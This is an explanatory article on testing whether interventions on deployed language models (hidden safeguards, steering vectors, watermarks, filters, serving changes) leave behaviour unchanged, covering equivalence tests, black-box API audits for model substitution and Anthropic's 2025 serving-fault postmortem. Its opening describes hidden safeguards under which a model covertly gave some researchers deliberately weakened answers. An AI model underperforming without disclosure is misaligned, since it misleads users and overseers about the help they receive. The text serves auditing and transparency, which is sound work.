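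A small average change can hide large changes to a few requests, as Fable 5's original hidden safeguards against frontier AI development show. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* lists altered prompts and steering vectors among their methods. Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune. The total variation distance, averaged over all requests, would then be at most about 0.0003, yet an affected researcher could get a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it.

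Forethought, a research organisation, argues that this contradicted Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how it wants the model to behave. Under the constitution, Claude should make clear when it isn't helping as well as it can. Forethought wants companies to pledge not to use hidden interventions that alter answers under certain conditions, and to publish a "system spec" that covers the deployed system as well as the model. A pledge would also give employees a clear basis for whistleblowing. Forethought warns that without such measures, companies could target one demographic group or even one person, and governments could pressure them to do so.

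Secrecy does have some security benefits, because attackers can learn from a visible block which wordings fail. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, quotes Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguards. The company said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand probing, whereas it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. But when Anthropic gave up the secrecy, it accepted that users should know what safeguards are in place and why.

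The security argument is much stronger for keeping an intervention's details secret than for hiding that it exists. A watermark needs a secret key, but Souverain notes that the AI Act requires providers to mark generated text, so there is little point in hiding that a watermark exists. Publishing a filter's exact threshold could help attackers, but saying that the filter covers biology helps an honest biologist understand a refusal. Similarly, under the Code, providers may remove details from their public summaries if publication would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information, but the AI Office receives the reports unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions.

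Disclosure can also become useless if it covers every minor software update. A company could reasonably record routine rounding changes in a technical log and give users prominent notice of anything that can change, block or mark their answers. The notice should state the intervention's purpose, when it acts and in what sense it preserves behaviour. Gruber's objection, that only the company can check for its watermark, would still apply unless outsiders also had access to a detector.

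For details that have to stay secret, Camargo suggests a signed, timestamped record containing cryptographic fingerprints of the weights, inference-time policies, sampler settings and software. Secure hardware would confirm that these were the versions running, and a tamper-evident log would record every change. Approved auditors could then check whether the company had changed anything between evaluation and deployment, and the company would not have to publish its keys or thresholds. People would still have to judge whether the recorded policy was acceptable.

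## How to test whether behaviour is unchanged

The most common error in claims that behaviour is unchanged is to treat a non-significant difference as no difference. Suppose a company tests a steered model on 1,000 questions, and it answers 79.6% correctly, compared with 80.0% for the reference system. The difference isn't statistically significant, but this doesn't show that steering leaves accuracy unchanged. As *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out, a non-significant p-value is consistent with equivalence, but also with a test too small to find a difference. A test on ten questions, for example, would almost never find one.

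### Margins and sample sizes

An equivalence test treats "unchanged" as the claim that needs evidence. Before the test, the evaluator sets an *equivalence margin*, the largest difference that will still count as unchanged. The evaluator then computes a 95% confidence interval for the difference. If the whole interval lies between the negative and positive margins, the result supports *equivalence*. If the claim is only that the new system is no worse, an interval entirely above the negative margin is enough to support it, and this is called *non-inferiority*.

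When both systems answer the same questions, the width of the interval for their difference in accuracy depends on how many answers flip between right and wrong. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) shows that if two systems are equally accurate and a share $f$ of $N$ answers flips, the standard error of this difference is $\sqrt{f/N}$.

In the example, suppose 42 answers went from right to wrong and 38 from wrong to right. Then $f$ is 8%, the standard error is 0.9 points, and the interval runs from −2.2 to +1.4 points. With a margin of one point, the company has shown neither equivalence nor non-inferiority, because steering may have lowered accuracy by two points.

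To have a 90% chance of showing equivalence when the two systems really are equally accurate, the company needs

$$N = \frac{f\,(1.96 + 1.645)^2}{\Delta^2} = \frac{0.08 \times 13.0}{0.01^2} \approx 10{,}400$$

questions, where $\Delta$ is the margin. The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval, and the 1.645 allows for chance differences in the sample. The number changes a great deal with the circumstances:

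| What the company wants to show, with a one-point margin | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Equivalence, 8% of answers flip | 10,400 |
| Equivalence, 2% of answers flip | 2,600 |
| Non-inferiority, 8% flip | 8,400 |
| Non-inferiority, 8% flip and a true drop of half a point | 33,600 |
| Equivalence, with different questions for each system | 41,600 for each |

Some answers flip even when nobody has changed the model. Kübler and colleagues at Amazon reran Llama 3.1 8B as it was, then ran it on other software and other hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of scored answers flipped, but accuracy changed by at most 0.14 percentage points over about 25,000 questions.

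They also switched the attention calculation and its stored intermediate results to 8-bit numbers, leaving the weights alone. The 70-billion-parameter model lost 0.29 points, with an interval of roughly 0 to 0.6. This drop was statistically significant but would pass a one-point margin. The 8-billion-parameter model lost 0.79 points and would not pass, because its interval of about 0.4 to 1.2 includes losses greater than one point.

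Kübler and colleagues suggest saving computing time by dropping questions whose answers are unlikely to flip. They ran the unaltered model ten times with a little randomness and removed the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This nearly halved a benchmark of 12,032 questions and kept 86–89% of the flips in two later comparisons. The method is better for finding damage than for showing equivalence, because the lost flips might mostly go in one direction.

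The margin should be based on how much harm someone is prepared to accept, which statistics can't determine, and the number of test questions should then be based on the margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a margin of two points, on the grounds that its 2,000 test items could not show a smaller difference, and advises a smaller margin where mistakes are serious. For a service that answers a million medical questions a day, a two-point margin would permit 20,000 extra wrong answers daily.

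*NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, shows that a wide margin can hide measurable differences. With a margin of ten points, all 12 models that scored above the floor counted as equally good in both languages, although four of them had a statistically significant gap, of up to 4.8 points. That margin may be reasonable for comparing the difficulty of puzzles, but it would be useless for a rate of harmful answers that starts at 1%.

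A test is also less convincing when researchers choose the margin after seeing their results, because they can then pick one that fits. *PRISM* (2026), a study of activation interventions in models that use tools, applied a margin of seven points that a reviewer had suggested after the main results were known. All five comparisons fell inside it, and the paper rightly labels this analysis exploratory.

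### Comparing samples of text

Accuracy covers only what a benchmark scores. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the text itself. A tester collects responses to the same prompts from the reference system $P$ and from the system under test $Q$, and asks whether responses from the same system resemble each other more than responses from different systems. With $k(y,y')$ as a measure of resemblance, the statistic is an estimate of

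$$\mathbb{E}_{P,P}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{Q,Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{P,Q}[k(y,y')].$$

Their preferred $k$, the Hamming string kernel, counts the positions at which two responses have the same token. Suppose two systems write one-word weather reports using the same two words, and the first writes "grey" with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.5. Two reports from the first system match 52% of the time, two from the second match 50% of the time, and one from each match 50% of the time. The statistic is $0.52 + 0.50 - 2 \times 0.50 = 0.02$, and it would be zero for identical systems. To check whether an observed value could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the responses between the two sets many times and recomputes the statistic each time.

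With 25 prompts and an average of ten responses to each, the test detected coarser number formats and a green-list watermark with a median power of 77.4%, or about three times in four. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic. It also detected fine-tuning on computer code after only 42 training steps, using the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints (services through which customers can call a model) that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the published weights under both number formats that they accepted as legitimate. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

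A test that uses the Hamming kernel compares only how often each token appears at each position, so it can miss changes a watermark makes to which tokens occur together. In the earlier diary example, a watermark without masking wrote "grey" twice 60% of the time and never mixed the two words, although each word alone had the right probability. If the two words always fall at the same positions, the statistic for that change is zero, and no number of samples would reveal it.

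### Audits of served models since 2025

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test meant to catch a dishonest provider that replaces only some of the responses. As *DiFR* describes it, the auditor draws one response per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a local copy of the model, then checks where the service's tokens rank under the local model's probabilities. If the two systems match, every rank should be equally likely. The test had more power than its predecessor against partial substitution. It also doesn't rely on unusual prompts, which a provider could recognise and send to the genuine model.

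Honest providers are a harder problem for auditors. They use different temperatures, cut-offs, repetition penalties and default system prompts, usually without documenting them. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore compares a service with a whole set of legitimate configurations. It has three steps:

1. For every response, it measures how much more surprising the tokens are to the advertised model than that model's own typical text would be, in standard deviations.
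2. It finds the one temperature at which these scores average out to zero across the batch, which absorbs most differences in settings.
3. It counts the responses that still score above 3, and compares the count with the highest threshold that any legitimate configuration requires.

The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints for two open models. When a provider answered 10% of 200 requests with another model, *API-TAIL* detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Adapted versions of the two older tests, which *API-TAIL* calibrated to tolerate the same honest variation, never detected the main substitute in the settings compared. An audit costs under 16 cents in API charges. But detection can depend on who serves the substitute. In one setting with long responses and default sampling, the substitute was the previous release of the same model.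 With 400 requests, *API-TAIL* detected it 93% of the time when a third-party provider served it, but never when the developer's own platform did.

This audit checks which model a provider is running and is designed to ignore changes that could matter for safety. A provider that raises the temperature from 1 to 1.5 could pass, even though this change made a one-in-a-million token a hundred times more likely in the earlier two-token example.

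*KBF* (2026) identifies a model by its answers to questions at the edge of its knowledge. Across 16 production endpoints, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a provider money, and it raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. In simulations where a provider mixed two models, it detected 95% of cases once the substitute handled 15% of requests. For agents, *AgentProv* (2026) compares how often a model picks each available tool. The tester sorts responses into a short list of options, so enough samples will reveal any difference in how often the model picks each one.

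Other methods monitor a service over time. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for *border inputs*, prompts for which the two most likely first output tokens are practically tied. At temperature zero, rounding makes the service return sometimes one token and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model breaks the tie, so the service returns only one of them.

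The method needs only five such prompts, with three one-token responses to each. In tests on nine small models, it gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one 90% of the time. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year. The best competing method that also relied only on text reached 61% at that price, and needed $67 a year to reach 88%. Over 23 days, Chauvin and colleagues found lasting changes at 8 of 53 commercial endpoints. One provider, Together AI, confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a newer, larger one.

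Monitoring can be even more sensitive if a service also reports its tokens' log-probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) detect a single step of fine-tuning by averaging the log-probabilities for one output token, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods.

These methods are sensitive enough to detect a single step of fine-tuning, which may have no effect that anyone would care about. They are therefore good at detecting that a system is no longer the one the developer tested, but poor at showing whether the change matters. When they detect a change, the developer still has to test whether the difference exceeds the margin.

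### Why samples can't cover every possible text

All these tests reduce responses to a few features. A general test would have to detect any difference of a given size between two distributions, wherever it occurred. Chan, Valiant and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, prove that for $n$ possible outcomes, the number of samples needed grows as

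$$\max\left(\frac{n^{2/3}}{\varepsilon^{4/3}},\; \frac{n^{1/2}}{\varepsilon^{2}}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is twice the total variation distance. For the $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ possible texts of twenty tokens and a distance of 0.05, this comes to about $10^{64}$ samples, leaving aside a constant factor. For an agent choosing among ten tools, it comes to a few hundred.

The first figure is a worst case. Models give nearly all their probability to a small share of possible texts, which is one reason the string kernel works with ten responses per prompt. But the change a tester is worried about may not affect common texts. If a restricted test finds a difference, that is good evidence that the system has changed, but a result of no difference is evidence only about the features, prompts and settings tested. For example, a test on tool choices can support a claim about which tools an agent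 uses, but not about what it writes to customers.

### Rare failures

Suppose testers see no harmful responses in $n$ independent attempts. If the true rate of harmful responses were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives $p \approx 3/n$, a shortcut that *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. So 3,000 attempts with no harmful responses support only the claim, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.1%. To put the rate below one in a million, testers would need three million such attempts.

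The rule assumes that the test detects every harmful response and that the responses are independent. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises reviewers to check how thoroughly a trial monitored for harm before they interpret a count of zero. If an automated judge recognises only half of harmful responses and flags none of 3,000, the rate of harmful responses is bounded below 0.2% rather than 0.1%. If all the responses are generated with the same watermark key, they may not be independent, and the effective sample size can be far smaller than the number of responses.

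The bound applies to the average over the tested mix of prompts. If one kind of request makes up 0.05% of the traffic and always fails, a random sample of 3,000 requests has a 22% chance of containing none of that kind.

If neither the reference system nor the steered one gives a harmful response in testing, the ratio between their rates of harm could still be almost anything. With 3,000 responses from each, the rates could be one in a million and one in 1,100, a ratio of about 900. For a 90% chance of detecting a statistically significant difference when the rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, a company needs about 31,000 responses from each system. To support a bound on the ratio for a rare harm, it therefore has to use importance sampling or a mathematical argument about the intervention.

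### What access from inside adds

A company can examine its own language model one token at a time, by fixing the beginning of a response and sampling what comes next. *Testing probability distributions using conditional samples* (Canonne, Ron and Servedio, 2012) shows that several standard tests need fewer queries when the tester can restrict the outcomes and sample from those that remain. The number of queries falls from at least about the square root of the number of outcomes to a power of the logarithm of that number.

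Price and colleagues use this to estimate the total variation distance between two systems' full responses to a prompt. They draw each response $y$ from one of the two systems, chosen by coin flip, and average

$$\frac{|P(y) - Q(y)|}{P(y) + Q(y)}.$$

If "grey" has probability 0.6 in one system and 0.5 in the other, this is 0.09 for "grey" and 0.11 for "overcast", and the average is 0.1, which is exactly the distance. Every value lies between 0 and 1, so the number of responses needed doesn't depend on how many texts are possible. For responses of 500 tokens and an accuracy of 0.05, the number of queries is around 200,000 if the tester can read the token probabilities. With only sampled tokens and a top-20 cut-off, it is around two billion. (Both figures again leave out constant factors.)

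Rounding noise can look like a real difference, but it averages out over repeated queries. Price and colleagues repeatedly queried different programs for the same attention calculation and compared the results. For one pair, the estimated distance kept shrinking towards the noise level because one program called the other. For another pair, the distance settled at a positive value, which showed that the two programs produced different distributions.

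Comparing token probabilities suits steering and changes to serving software, but it can't test a watermark that acts after the model has computed those probabilities. To test such a watermark, the company can prove that the algorithm is correct and then run a *unit test*, an automated check of one small piece of code. For example, the test could give the sampler 100,000 random keys and two tokens, "grey" with a probability of 0.6 and another with 0.4. A correct sampler would choose "grey" between 59.7% and 60.3% of the time in 95% of such tests. A green list with a bonus of 1 would choose it about 59% of the time, and a tournament with three competitors about 58.8%, so the test would detect either. Further tests should cover repeated contexts, tokens with tiny probabilities and every sampler setting that users can choose.

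Since a company controls the random numbers, it can also run same-seed comparisons.

### Three faults that evaluations missed

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems made Claude's answers worse. The company had changed none of the models on purpose. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes them:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. It began with 0.8% of requests and got much worse after a routine change on 29 August.
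- From 25 August, a faulty setting on some of Google's TPU chips occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers.
- An update to the sampling code, also in late August, exposed a hidden fault in the compiler. An approximate version of top-k, meant to find the most probable tokens quickly, sometimes dropped the most probable one.

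Benchmarks and safety evaluations missed problems that users noticed. Anthropic says its evaluations weren't sensitive enough and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. Detailed user reports helped isolate the faults, according to Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025).

An average can miss the first fault, which misrouted 0.8% of requests. If the model normally gets 80% of answers right, accuracy would have fallen by only 0.64 points even if every misrouted request had failed. A test that allows a one-point drop would have passed the model, even with no measurement error.

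The harm was also concentrated. Once a request was misrouted, later requests from the same user tended to go to the same wrong server, and about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. On Google's cloud platform, the error affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests, so a test there would probably have missed it.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was surprised by the apparent absence of unit tests and by the company's plan to rely more on evaluations. The criticism is fair for a sampler that loses its most probable token, since a unit test can check that directly. But the compiler fault appeared only under some combinations of batch size, surrounding operations and debugging settings, so an isolated unit test could easily have passed. The test has to run on the production chips,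 with the production compiler and realistic batches.

Anthropic replaced the approximate calculation with an exact one, added a check for unexpected characters, and began running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Those steps didn't prevent the Claude Code problems of spring 2026, which arose in the product around the model. According to Anthropic, human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests all missed the bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce internally. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact public version.

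### A protocol

These cases suggest a procedure for any claim that an intervention leaves behaviour unchanged:

1. **Name the reference system and the claim.** Record the weights, sampler settings, system prompt, filters, number format and software version, and write down what someone will rely on the result for.
2. **Choose the criterion and the margin before collecting data.** The safety claim determines the criterion, and the harm that the company will accept determines the margin. If the interval crosses the margin, the result is inconclusive, and the company should report it that way.
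3. **Test the production configuration, with several keys.** Use the real routing, hardware and load. If a model's refusal rate varies between keys with a standard deviation of three points, ten keys leave an uncertainty of about 1.9 points either way, however many prompts the company tries with each.
4. **Sample repeatedly for each prompt.** One response per prompt can't reveal coupling, and it can't separate ordinary randomness from a change. Many responses to a few prompts don't replace a wide range of prompts, so the test needs both.
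5. **Break the results down by user group.** Define the groups in advance by occupation, language, product and platform, and collect enough data from each. Kübler and colleagues had one compressed model whose overall loss of 0.11 points was not significant, although its largest loss on a single benchmark was.
6. **Retest after updates.** Compare each new version with the original reference system, so that small losses can't accumulate unnoticed. Border inputs can provide a cheap daily alarm. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would go off about 18 times a year for no reason, so an alarm should persist for several days before it triggers a full test.

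For a watermark, the company should start with a proof and a unit test of the sampler. To test per-response equality on whole texts, it should draw a new random key for every response and run a two-sample test against unwatermarked texts. With one fixed key, the test would reject even a watermark that meets this criterion, because a single key does change the distribution. To test joint equality, the company should use the deployed keys, send the same prompt many times in the formats that customers use, and check whether the answers agree more often than unwatermarked ones do.

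Steering needs a non-inferiority test for each ability and an equivalence test for each behaviour that should stay the same, including refusals under adversarial prompts. The company should choose the vector and its strength using data that is not used in these tests. Testing many behaviours requires a larger sample for each one. If each of 66 behaviours has a 90% chance of passing when nothing has changed, and the results are independent, the chance that all of them pass is only 0.1%. Doubling the sample for each behaviour raises the chance that all 66 pass to about 90%.

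For an output filter, the company should use a shadow deployment to measure the block rate for each group of users. If the filter blocks none of 300 randomly chosen harmless requests from biologists, the block rate for such requests is below 1% with 95% confidence. The company should also replay responses that pass, to confirm that the filter doesn't change them, and test whatever users get after a block, including responses from any second model.

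To test a monitoring hook, the company should run the same prompts with the same seeds, with the hook on and off. If the kernels are deterministic and the outputs match on 3,000 randomly chosen prompts, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of similar prompts would give different outputs. Without deterministic kernels, outputs can differ even when the hook is off, so the company needs to decide in advance how many extra mismatches the hook may cause. In both cases, it should run the test under a realistic load, record delays, and check that nothing in the code lets the hook's reading stop or alter a reply.
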